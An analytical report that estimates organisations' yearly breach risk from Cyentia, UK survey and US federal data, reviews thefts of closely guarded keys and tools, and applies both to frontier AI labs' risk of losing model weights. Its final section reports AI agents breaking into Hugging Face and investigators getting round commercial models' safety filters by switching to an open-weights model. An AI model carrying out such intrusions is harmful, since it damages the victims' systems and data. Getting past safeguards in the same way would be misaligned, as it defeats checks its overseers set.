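Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) directly estimates an organisation's chance of having a security incident within a year. Cyentia is a research firm that also sells risk analysis, and CISA sponsored the study. Most of the data come from a commercial collection of more than 150,000 incidents, compiled from breach notices, company filings, lawsuits and freedom-of-information requests. Cyentia counted each organisation's incidents in rolling twelve-month windows from 2008 to 2024 and fitted a statistical model to the counts. According to the model, a typical organisation's chance of at least one incident in the next year rose from 2.5 per cent to 9.3 per cent over that period.

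Cyentia counts events that compromised an organisation's data or systems, which excludes failed attacks but includes accidental disclosures and system failures. Its latest estimate for manufacturers is 11.2 per cent, up from about 2 per cent fifteen years earlier. The estimate is 10.9 per cent for the public sector and 8.4 per cent for the information sector, which includes software companies. Because these figures include accidents and system failures, those for intrusions alone would be lower.

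These percentages depend heavily on which organisations the model counts. Nobody knows how many organisations exist, so Cyentia used the number that appear in its incident database. This leaves out organisations that have never had a publicly known incident, which raises the estimate. Earlier editions also gave a lower estimate, but Cyentia dropped it from this one. It argues that organisations prone to future incidents have probably had one already, and that a cautious estimate is better for managing risk.

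A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. The database gained about 3,000 incidents a quarter in 2024, or 12,000 over the year. If each incident hit a different organisation, and these victims were 9.3 per cent of all the organisations counted, there would be about 129,000 organisations in total. Britain alone has 1.4 million businesses with employees, according to the technical report for the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by DSIT, the UK's science and technology department. Even if all 12,000 victims worldwide had been British businesses, fewer than 1 per cent of British businesses would have had a publicly known incident that year.

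The 1 per cent figure may still be wrong, because many incidents never become public. Secrecy lowers the estimate and the choice of organisations raises it, and nobody has measured either error well enough to say which is larger. The study also can't show whether every organisation eventually has a breach, because its database includes only organisations that have had an incident.

Including only firms that have had a public incident also hides much of the difference between large and small firms. Cyentia separately compared the number of incidents in each size group with the number of firms of that size, using an outside business directory. The result was 620 for firms with more than $100 billion in revenue and 0.53 for those with less than $10 million. These figures are presumably each group's share of incidents divided by its share of firms, because at 620 incidents per firm, twenty of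 the largest firms would account for the whole year's total. On that reading, the largest firms have about 1,170 times as many incidents per firm as the smallest. In the study's appendix, however, the largest firms are only about six times as likely as the smallest to have at least one incident. Repeated incidents at large firms explain some of this gap. Much of the rest probably arises because the appendix figure covers only the few small firms that have had a public incident, not small firms in general.

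### The largest firms improved

The yearly chance rose overall but fell among the very largest companies. For firms with more than $100 billion in revenue, it fell by 50 per cent according to the study's key findings, but by a third according to the main text. It more than doubled for firms with revenue below $1 billion according to the key findings, but for those below $100 million according to the main text. Cyentia doesn't explain either difference.

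A fall of either size matters for the inevitability claim, because an intrusion is certain in the long run only if the yearly chance doesn't fall too fast. These companies probably give attackers more ways in than any others, yet their record seems to have improved while that of much smaller firms got worse. Cyentia says it can't tell why from its data. It suggests that criminals may have moved to easier victims, that bigger security budgets may have helped, or that regulators may have pushed large companies to improve, and only the last two would be evidence that prevention works.

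Some of the overall rise in recorded incidents may reflect more reporting. Quarterly incidents in the public record grew from about 450 in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, and Cyentia attributes part of the early growth to new laws that required companies to disclose breaches. It thinks a second surge, from about 2019, came from ransomware, which is hard to hide because it stops a business from working. It attributes the public sector's high count to stricter disclosure rules than companies face.

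Recent figures are also incomplete because incidents take time to reach the official record. This delay explains the sharp drop in incidents that the database shows at the end of 2024. Cyentia found more than 3,500 incidents for that quarter in news reports collected by Feedly, a monitoring company.

### One year and ten years

The Fortune 1000 is a list of the largest American companies by revenue, so researchers can count the companies that had no incident as well as those that did. Cyentia Institute's earlier *Information Risk Insight Study 20/20* drew on 56,000 events at 35,000 organisations and found that just over 60 per cent of the Fortune 1000 had at least one event in a decade. Help Net Security's *Over 60% of the Fortune 1000 had at least one public breach* gives the study's yearly estimates as one in four for the Fortune 1000, nearly half for the largest 250, and below 2 per cent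 for small and medium-sized businesses.

The yearly and ten-year figures are inconsistent if every company faces the same risk. A 25 per cent chance each year would give 94 per cent of companies at least one incident in ten years. A ten-year figure of 60 per cent would imply a yearly chance of about 9 per cent.

Repeat victims could account for the gap. If a quarter of the companies had an incident each year, but only 60 per cent had one during the decade, the average victim had incidents in about four of the ten years. In an extreme case, 60 per cent of companies would have a 42 per cent chance of an incident each year and the rest would have no chance. About a quarter of all companies would then have an incident in a single year, and almost exactly 60 per cent would have one over ten years.

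Size explains only some of that concentration. If the largest 250 companies each have a 50 per cent chance of an incident each year, the other 750 must each have about a 17 per cent chance for the average to be 25 per cent. At those rates, 88 per cent of the Fortune 1000 would have an incident within ten years, which is still far above 60 per cent. So companies of similar size must differ a good deal in how often they have incidents, whether because of their industry, defences or how much they disclose.

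A rising rate could also help explain the gap, since the one-in-four figure might apply only to the end of the decade. But if the yearly chance had risen steadily from 5 to 25 per cent, 81 per cent of companies would still have had an incident by the end. And Cyentia's later study found a falling rate for the very largest firms.

The gap could also come from Cyentia's modelling. If the yearly estimate left out companies with no recorded incident, as the 2025 model does, the average across the whole Fortune 1000 would be 15 per cent a year, which compounds to 80 per cent over ten years. This seems less likely, because the chart that Help Net Security reproduces is labelled as the percentage of Fortune 1000 firms with known breaches, which suggests a direct count.

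So repeat victims are probably the main reason, and other data support this. Cyentia Institute's *Could we have multiple security incidents in a single year?* (2025) reports that its estimates for repeated incidents within one year have risen substantially since 2022. In the latest British government survey, businesses that were victims of cyber crime had a median of three crimes in a year and a mean of 19, so a minority of them must have had a great many.

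A company's own history is therefore useful evidence about its risk. In the extreme version above, a company that had an incident last year has a 42 per cent chance of another this year, compared with 25 per cent for a company chosen at random. A company that knew of no incidents in the past decade would have good reason to think it belonged to the safer group, provided it would have noticed one.

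Nearly 40 per cent of the largest American companies had no publicly known incident in ten years. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that all large firms have been hacked, unless many of them hid incidents or never detected them.

### What 43 per cent of British businesses had

Surveys can pick up incidents that never become public. For the British survey, the research company Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and weighted the answers to represent businesses of all sizes. DSIT reports that 43 per cent had identified a "breach or attack" in the previous twelve months. The figure was 69 per cent for large businesses and 63 per cent for those in information and communication.

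Most of these events were not breaches as this report uses the word. The survey includes failed attacks, and it counts a phishing attack whenever staff receive a fraudulent email, even if no one clicks. Phishing affected 38 per cent of businesses and ransomware 1 per cent. About half of the affected businesses experienced only phishing, and excluding them from the count would lower the survey's headline figure to about 21 per cent.

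Given that definition, 43 per cent is surprisingly low. One large business told the interviewers that it blocked more than 1,000 phishing attempts a week, and few businesses with an email address can have gone a year without receiving one. Many smaller firms probably didn't notice the emails or didn't think them worth mentioning. The gap between the smallest firms (42 per cent) and large ones (69 per cent) may therefore be partly due to differences in monitoring, as DSIT suggests.

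The survey's percentages for consequences apply only to the 43 per cent of businesses that were affected, so multiplying them by 0.43 gives a rough rate for all businesses.

| Outcome in the past year | Share of affected businesses | Share of all businesses (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the listed bad outcomes | 19% | 8% |
| Temporary loss of access to files or networks | 8% | 3% |
| Money stolen | 3% | 1.3% |
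| Personal data altered, destroyed or taken | 2% | 0.9% |
| Organisational data altered, destroyed or taken | 2% | 0.9% |

Some businesses had more than one of these outcomes, so the rows can't be added together. In total, between 1 and 3 per cent of businesses had money stolen or data altered, destroyed or taken. DSIT also estimates from the survey that 19 per cent of businesses were victims of a cyber crime, a stricter category that leaves out attacks stopped by software. Without phishing, the share is 3 per cent, which is similar to the range above.

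Large businesses reported more serious incidents. In the past year, 7 per cent reported ransomware and 3 per cent reported that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to files or networks. Among large businesses with any breach or attack, 3 per cent had assets, trade secrets or intellectual property lost or stolen, compared with less than 0.5 per cent of all affected businesses. That is about 2 per cent of all large businesses, and it is the survey's closest measure of the loss of a core asset.

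However, Ipsos interviewed only 155 large businesses, so the 2 per cent probably represents about three firms, and the true rate could be below 1 per cent or above 5. Even the 69 per cent has a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points either way. The information and communication sample was smaller still, at 81 businesses. The share of businesses in that sector that were victims of cyber crime fell from 43 to 22 per cent in a year. DSIT thinks the sector's defences may be getting stronger, but such a steep fall may also be partly due to which firms happened to respond.

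DSIT warns of two reasons why the survey may undercount. Businesses can't report what they haven't detected, and those that have suffered a serious incident may be less willing to take part, though DSIT has no direct evidence of this second problem. Both would make the rates for data theft too low, particularly for espionage, which victims may discover late and prefer not to discuss.

### American government agencies

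The British survey leaves out most public bodies, so it gives no rate for governments. In the United States, OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* lists 32,211 incidents at federal agencies in the year to September 2023, or about 88 a day.

OMB puts about 99 per cent of the incidents agencies reported in the lowest categories, which cover "unsubstantiated or inconsequential" events. Agencies must report anything whose cause they can't establish within 72 hours, so some of the incidents may have been harmless faults. In the largest group, 38 per cent of the total, authorised users broke their agency's rules. About 10 per cent involved lost or stolen equipment.

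Agencies judged 11 incidents to be "major". Thomas (2026), in *FBI Warns Congress*, explains that the legal term covers potential harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, as well as significant risks to personal data, and that agencies must notify Congress within seven days. OMB rates all incidents on a different scale, on which 31 reached "medium" and none went higher. Those ratings alone would suggest that nothing serious happened that year, but ransomware attackers hit a contractor holding Medicare data on 2.8 million people.

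The 11 incidents counted as breaches were of very different kinds. Three involved no outside attacker. The tax authority published confidential forms by mistake for the second time, a developer at the Interior Department accidentally exposed staff records from 36 agencies, and an employee of the consumer finance regulator sent data on about 256,000 people to a personal email account. At least four of the others happened on contractors' systems.

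In one major incident, a state-backed group tricked an employee in the office of the Treasury's inspector general into giving up a login and had access to the account for about 15 hours. According to OMB, further layers of defence kept the group from reaching any information. A tally that treats major incidents as failures would include this one, even though containment seems to have worked.

The report lists 23 large civilian agencies and about 80 smaller ones. Seven of the large agencies, about 30 per cent, had at least one major incident that year, but only one of the smaller agencies did. The large agencies' rate is close to Cyentia's one in four for the Fortune 1000. The two figures count different kinds of events, and the government figure covers only one year, but both suggest that a very large organisation should expect a serious incident every few years.

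The total number of federal incidents has changed little. Security Magazine gives 31,107 for fiscal 2018 and 28,581 for 2019, and Security Today's *Federal Agencies Reported More Than 30,000 Cyber Incidents In FY22* (2023) gives 32,509 for 2021. The original total for 2022 was 30,659, which GAO's *Urgent Action Needed to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing the Nation* (2024) still used, but OMB later corrected it to 29,319. The correction of 1,340 incidents is about half the size of a typical year-to-year change.

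The official explanations for these changes are also suspicious, because they use better security to explain both a fall and a rise in incidents. The government's annual report linked the fall in 2019 to better security programmes, but when incidents rose in 2023, agencies said the main reasons included better detection. Both explanations could be true, but if better security can either raise or lower the count, the count is a poor measure of security.

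HSToday's *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases 2025 Year in Review* reports that CISA handled more than 30,000 incidents in 2025. This figure isn't comparable to the steady federal total, although the two look similar, because CISA also takes reports from outside the federal government.

Serious intrusions at government agencies continued in 2026. In February, the FBI detected an intrusion into an unclassified system that held surveillance records and personal data from its investigations, and declared a major incident. Thomas reports that the intruders got in through an outside vendor and that several news outlets named China as the suspect. Later that year, Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* described intrusions at all four agencies within days of each other (ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies). Business Today's *CIA and ODNI hit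 by cyber breach, unclassified data affected* quotes ODNI as saying that classified systems were not disrupted. These cases show that intrusions still happen at agencies with strong reasons to protect themselves, but a few news stories can't show how often.

### A few very large losses

All these rates count incidents equally, but losses vary enormously from one incident to another. In Cyentia's data for 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, more than 20 times as much. A few huge losses can produce this kind of gap. If twenty incidents cost $600,000 each and one costs $282 million, the mean is $14 million, even though no incident costs close to that amount.

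Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, and DSIT stopped publishing average costs this year partly because averages of such data are unreliable. With a heavy tail, an organisation can have many incidents and still learn little about how bad its worst one could be. A company that had recorded ten years of stolen mailboxes and lost laptops could roughly estimate the cost of next year's stolen mailbox, but not what it would lose if someone took its core asset.

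Most incidents in Cyentia's database have no recorded loss, and the recorded losses are mainly costs that are easy to count, such as legal settlements and lost revenue. Such records wouldn't include the harm a thief could do to other people with a stolen AI model.

### Which figures apply to a frontier lab

The sources measure such different things that an average of their rates would mean nothing.

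| Source | Event | Group | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute, 2025 study | Publicly known incident, including accidents | Organisations with an incident on record | One year, latest estimate | 9.3%; information sector 8.4%; public sector 10.9% |
| Help Net Security, on Cyentia's 2020 study | Known cyber loss event | Fortune 1000 | One year | About 25%; nearly 50% for the largest 250 |
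| Cyentia Institute, 2020 study | At least one known incident | Fortune 1000 | Ten years | Just over 60% |
| DSIT | Any breach or attack noticed, including failures | UK businesses with employees | One year, to late 2025 | 43%; large businesses 69% |
| DSIT | Cyber crime other than phishing | UK businesses with employees | One year, to late 2025 | 3% |
| DSIT | Assets or trade secrets lost or stolen | Large UK businesses | One year, to late 2025 | About 2% (calculated, from about three firms) |
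| OMB | Incident judged major | 23 large US civilian agencies | Fiscal 2023 | About 30% (calculated) |

A frontier lab doesn't belong to any group that these researchers have sampled well. It is an information company, but it attracts much stronger attackers than most software firms do. It may have the revenue of a very large corporation but far fewer staff and fewer old systems. That should give attackers fewer ways in, though the lab should also create more of them by changing its software constantly and giving many researchers access to valuable files.

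The figures can still narrow the estimated risk of ordinary incidents. Cyentia estimates that firms with revenue between $10 billion and $100 billion are about 2.5 times as likely as the median organisation to have an incident in a year. If the median is near 9.3 per cent, that gives about 23 per cent, close to the older estimate for the Fortune 1000. A large lab could reasonably assume a yearly chance between 10 and 50 per cent of an incident serious enough to become public. Even at 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such incident within ten years is 65 per cent if the risk stays constant. The lab might go a decade without one, but it would be unwise to count on that when so many capable attackers are interested in it.

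The figures are much weaker evidence about the chance of losing model weights. The British estimate for trade secrets, about 2 per cent a year, would give an 18 per cent chance over ten years. But it comes from about three firms, and the category includes lost equipment. Possibly none of those firms had anything that a foreign state would spend millions of dollars to steal.

These sources would probably also miss the theft of model weights. Cyentia warns that its data under-represent events that have no immediate visible effect or that companies aren't legally required to disclose. Copying a model leaves the original in place and the lab's service running, and most breach-notification laws don't apply if the thief takes no personal data.

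The labs' own history is too short to give a reliable estimate of the risk of theft. Suppose five labs each went five years without losing their weights, and would have noticed a theft. Together they would have 25 lab-years of experience. If each lab's true chance of theft were 11 per cent a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no thefts in that time. Ruling out a yearly risk of 5 per cent or more to the same standard would take about 58 lab-years without a theft, and the attackers and the value of the models would have to stay the same throughout.

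## Whether a small, closely guarded secret can be kept

Spy agencies and technology companies guarded secrets as important as model weights long before frontier labs existed, and several lost them. The best-kept secrets are keys that hardly anyone ever uses, so they are a poor guide to whether a lab can protect weights it needs all day.

### RSA's seeds and the spy agencies' tools

RSA sells SecurID, a login check in which a small device shows a code that changes about once a minute. The device calculates each code from the time and a secret number called a seed. RSA kept copies of the seeds, and anyone who stole them could calculate the same codes.

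In March 2011 RSA told customers that it had found an "extremely sophisticated" attack in progress, but would say only that the intruders had extracted "certain information" about SecurID. The Cyber Safety Review Board later said the intruders had stolen the secret keys that SecurID devices use to generate login codes. Tens of millions of people used the devices at the time.

RSA noticed the intruders while they were still at work but didn't stop them in time. WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* describes how Todd Leetham of RSA tracked them for three or four days and almost caught up with them. RSA had kept the seeds apart from its main network except for one link. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's (2021) *The Story of the 2011 RSA Hack*, Leetham said the link connected the seed store to a single server on the internet-connected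 network, through a firewall that allowed no other connections.

In June, SecureIDNews' *RSA answers questions regarding security breach* (2011) reported that RSA had confirmed someone used the stolen information in a failed attack on the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. RSA then offered new devices to customers who mainly protected intellectual property and company networks. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* adds that RSA instead offered banks and similar customers extra checks on risky logins. Stolen seeds can be replaced, but RSA took nearly three months to offer replacements.

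The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concludes that an employee stole a large collection of the agency's hacking tools in spring 2016. The agency did not find out until March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had them. The CIA had so few records of what people did on the network that it could only estimate the size of the theft at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. A court later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

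The tools were very valuable but not closely guarded. Staff shared administrators' passwords, nothing effective stopped them from copying files to removable drives, and old data stayed available indefinitely. The network still met all the agency's security requirements at the time. The unit that built the tools had also prepared no way to limit the harm if they got out. Sen. Ron Wyden obtained the CIA report after it became evidence in a court case, according to his office's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*. Without that case, outsiders might still think the tools had been well protected.

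The NSA has published no such account of its own loss. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to release the agency's hacking tools. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the thief may have had them for about three years. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed the flaw that the most damaging tool exploited, but many organisations were slow to install the fix. The group published the tool in April, and in May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, self-copying ransomware, to more than 200,000 computers. The US government blamed North Korea.

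### Two keys to other people's systems

Microsoft still didn't know how it had lost its signing key when the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its inquiry. The board found that the breach was preventable. The earliest misuse Microsoft could see was in mid-May 2023, a month before the State Department noticed. But logs usually lasted only 30 days, so the misuse may have started earlier.

The theft could have happened at any time after Microsoft created the key in 2016. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that the key had ended up in a file recording a software crash, which intruders had reached through an engineer's account in 2021. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of the key being in any such file, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024. If the 2021 date is right, Storm-0558 had the key for about two years before anyone knew.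 The Board couldn't establish whether the group had taken other keys. It recommended that cloud providers record every access to such keys and keep the records for at least two years after a key expires.

BeyondTrust, an American security company, sells software that lets a help desk control an employee's computer remotely. In 2024 intruders stole a key that protected this service. The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025) reports that they got the key through a flaw in another company's program, that the key worked on a separate cloud account running the service, and that the theft affected 17 customers. One was the US Treasury, which told the Senate in a letter that the intruders had got into staff computers and opened unclassified documents (U.S. Treasury Department, 2024). According to Nextgov's *US charges 12 Chinese nationals for hacks into government systems* (2025), the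 places they reached included the sanctions office, the committee that reviews foreign investments and the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary.

It isn't clear how long this went unnoticed. According to the company's account in CRN's *BeyondTrust Discloses Compromise Of Remote Support Software*, the attack began on 2 December, when staff saw odd behaviour. They confirmed it on 5 December and cancelled the key the same day, but the Treasury couldn't recall the documents. The U.S. Justice Department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* (2025) alleges, however, that a Chinese hacker, Yin Kecheng, took part in the Treasury intrusion from about September. If so, the intruders had up to three months. The Treasury had sanctioned Yin in January, before the charges, according to its *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*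 (2025), but he remained at large.

### Thieves who didn't need the key

An attacker can sometimes use a key without stealing it. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that released funds only when several people approved a transfer with their own keys. The thieves tampered with an outside supplier's software so that it showed the approvers a routine transfer while they were signing away control of the wallet. Bybit noticed within hours, but nobody can cancel a completed cryptocurrency transfer.

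DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. An intruder got into its network in June 2011 and used its systems to sign at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in special hardware, but it had left some of the keys active and usable from its network, so the intruder could sign with them without extracting them.

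DigiNotar noticed the break-in after about a month. It cancelled the false certificates it knew of, but missed the one for Google, and told the public nothing. Someone used the Google certificate to spy on the email of perhaps 300,000 people in Iran, until a user there saw a browser warning in late August and reported it. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it was bankrupt within a month.

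### Keys with no known loss

The DNSSEC root key is probably the most elaborately protected civilian cryptographic key. The domain name system turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a machine, and DNSSEC adds signatures that let a computer check that nobody has forged the answer. All those signatures depend on the root key, which ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, has managed since 2010.

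ICANN keeps copies of the key at two guarded sites in the United States, inside devices that erase their contents if someone tries to open them. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites to use the key. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must be there to switch on the device. They follow a published script while ICANN streams the event online. The root key signs a set of less important keys, which are used for daily signing over the next few months.

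Requiring three people to cooperate makes bribery much harder. Suppose each of the seven has an independent 5 per cent chance of giving in to a bribe or a threat. The chance that enough of them would give in is 30 per cent if one person can copy the key alone, but about 0.4 per cent if it takes three. A state that could threaten all seven at once would have better odds, but it would still have to get past ICANN's own staff, the locks and the cameras.

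These precautions are inconvenient. In February 2020 ICANN had to postpone a ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open. The delay did little harm because the daily keys were already signed for weeks ahead.

Large certificate authorities keep their most important keys, called root keys, in hardware that is disconnected from any network. They use a root key only to approve intermediate keys, which sign the certificates for websites. If a thief gets an intermediate key, the company can cancel it and approve another. Industry rules require that an auditor witness the creation of a root key or that the company record it on video. No major authority is publicly known to have lost an offline root key.

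However, thieves may not have tried very hard to steal the DNSSEC root key. To use it against someone, an attacker would also have to intercept that person's traffic, and many computers don't check the signatures anyway. The Microsoft key that Storm-0558 used was worth far more to a spy because it opened mailboxes anywhere in the world without interception.

### Thefts that nobody hears about

Counting these cases would not give a reliable rate, because they are famous examples and nobody has a list of all well-guarded secrets from which to draw a fair sample.

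Most of the losses also came to light because of something the thief did. WikiLeaks and the Shadow Brokers published what they had, Storm-0558 used its key against a customer with good monitoring, and Bybit's money disappeared. A thief who kept quiet might never have appeared in the record. The CIA admitted that if someone had stolen its tools for a foreign state and not published them, it "might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of most of the data on similar agency systems.

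A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of security than it seems. Even if the DNSSEC root key had a 17 per cent chance of being stolen each year, there would be about a one in twenty chance of no theft in sixteen years. Certificate authorities have more combined experience. Suppose 50 of them each kept a root key for ten years without a known loss. If every theft would have been discovered, that record would rule out a yearly risk above about 0.6 per cent per key, by the same standard. If only one theft in four would have been discovered, the limit would be about 2.4 per cent.

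Thefts of certificate keys are more likely to be discovered now than in 2011. Major browsers require certificate authorities to list new certificates in public logs, so a thief who forges one must either list it publicly or risk browsers rejecting it. There is no equivalent log that would help reveal the theft of a model.

### How weights differ from keys

A signing key can stay inside a device that takes in documents and returns signatures, so nobody has to see the key. A model can't run this way on a small sealed device, because the chips running it must read billions of weights for every word it produces.

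| | Offline root key | Weights of a model in use | Effect on the weights' defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few kilobytes at most | Terabytes | Helps, because copying is slower and easier to notice |
| Use | A few times a year | All day | Hurts |
| Copies | A handful, in sealed devices | Many, on fast networked machines | Hurts |
| People who need access | A few, who must act together | Researchers and engineers, often working alone | Hurts |
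| After a theft | The owner can replace the key | The lab can't recall the copy | Hurts |
| Evidence of a theft | Forged signatures may turn up | The thief can use the model in private | Hurts |
| Misuse without theft | The intruder can sign what he likes | The intruder can use the model until the lab shuts him out | Mostly helps |

The CIA case offers some evidence that large files are harder to steal. The agency kept finished versions of its tools in a folder of several terabytes, and it assessed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have that folder. One reason was the folder's size, which made it harder to export. But the folder was also better protected than the rest, so size wasn't the only obstacle. The agency's upper estimate for the whole theft was 34 terabytes, which suggests that an employee with time and a removable drive can take a very large file if nobody is watching.

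The last row of the table also favours the lab. DigiNotar's intruder got all he needed by using its keys without copying them. An intruder at a lab who can only send questions to a model loses access when the lab closes his account, although he may have collected enough answers to train a weaker copy.

The comparison with Microsoft's key is more worrying because that key was also in constant use by a large online service. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted such keys kept in isolated hardware but accepted that the traditional devices may not be viable at some scales. If heavy use makes a key of a few kilobytes difficult to isolate, terabytes of weights will be much harder to isolate.

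A lab can still use some of the methods that protect root keys. It can encrypt stored weights and keep the decryption key in sealed hardware, though it must release that key, or the decrypted weights, to every machine that runs the model. It can also require several people to approve any bulk copy. The three-of-seven calculation applies equally to copying weights, provided no engineer can bypass the approval.

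Hardly any of this protects a lab's research methods, because nobody can seal what researchers carry in their heads inside a device.

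## What has been taken from AI companies so far

As of December 2026, no company or government had confirmed that an outsider had stolen the weights of a closed frontier model. Attackers had accessed much other material at AI companies, including data-centre designs, internal messages, source code and customers' data. Two developers had also lost control of model weights after giving copies to people outside their companies.

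### Google's data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding was a software engineer who worked on the data centres where Google trains and runs AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began uploading confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files described Google's AI chips, the networking hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would help someone build a system for training large models, but they didn't amount to a model. Prosecutors first said he had uploaded more than 500 files, and later said more than 1,000.

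Within weeks of the first upload, a Chinese start-up had offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in China. Google did not question him until December 2023. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that Google had noticed him moving files to a personal account while he was in China. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later, according to ABC News' *Ex-Google software engineer charged with stealing AI technology*, Google learned that he had presented himself as a Chinese company's chief executive at a conference in Beijing. Google also reviewed surveillance footage that showed another employee scanning Ding's badge to make him appear to be at work.

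Google therefore took about 18 months to notice, compared with the median of 122 days that Mandiant found for espionage. Nearly a year of uploads hadn't led anyone to question him. But Google found a lot of evidence within weeks of having a reason to look, so its records seem to have been much better than the CIA's.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence couldn't prove Ding "knew or intended" at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing,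 and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). A sentence of under a year may not deter an employee with an offer of an executive job abroad, so a lab probably can't rely on the courts to prevent such thefts.

### Two sets of leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta could ask websites to take the files down, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

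In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model that turned out to come from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive confirmed within days that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model and carried a watermark, a hidden pattern that can help a developer trace a leak but can't stop anyone from using the file. This is probably one of the cases RAND counted in 2024, when it reported at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two.

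Neither leak required a break-in, and better defences around the developers' own networks would not have prevented them. The risk depended on how many people had a copy. If each recipient has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights (an invented figure), a leak is about 99 per cent likely with 1,000 recipients and about 10 per cent likely with 20.

As with the CIA's tools, the developers learned of the leaks only because someone published the files.

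### OpenAI's internal messages

In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then the company's most capable model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports OpenAI's reply that the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace messaging service. These accounts can both be true if staff discussed GPT-4 in those channels. The public learned of the intrusion from press reports in mid-2024, more than a year later.

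Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone who could open it could see details of projects unrelated to their own work. They said it also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code. OpenAI says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights.

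Employees had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some concluded that their managers cared more about keeping up with competitors. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that leaders in such a tense race "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. The complaints come from people unhappy enough to talk to a reporter, but they fit Ross Anderson's argument that companies neglect security when being first to market matters more.

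### Taking a model's value without its weights

A rival that can't get a model's weights can still train its own model on that model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. According to *AI Labs Unite Against Model Theft*, in April the big American labs began sharing intelligence about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

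Distillation is hard to stop because each request can look like ordinary use. For example (the figures are invented), a rival that wanted 10 million answers could open 20,000 accounts and ask ten questions a day from each for 50 days. A lab therefore has to look for patterns across many accounts, and sharing intelligence may help with that.

Flaws in a lab's service can also make distillation cheaper. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw that the security company Xint says it found at OpenAI. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, the record of a model's intermediate steps, from one model to another. A rival would learn more from these traces than from the final answer alone.

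It makes sense to count distillation separately from breaches because nobody breaks in, although labs often describe it as theft. Every lab that sells access to a model gives customers material for distillation, so counting it as a breach would make breaches close to inevitable for any lab with a public product, however good its security is.

Unauthorised use is a separate kind of incident. In April 2026, people used a contractor's access to run Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations. The unauthorised users could do whatever the model allowed, but only until Anthropic shut them out.

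### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, nobody had publicly connected the agents with OpenAI.

Hugging Face's investigators wanted AI models to help them analyse the attackers' commands. They first tried leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the material, according to *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face*, a blog post by the security company ElcomSoft. Hugging Face said the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Z.ai had published a month earlier. Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so it also avoided sending the attack data to another company.

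That experience gives some support to the case for publishing model weights, because a defender could use an open model for work that restrictions on closed models blocked. But a provider could solve the same problem by giving approved investigators a less restricted version, which weakens the argument.

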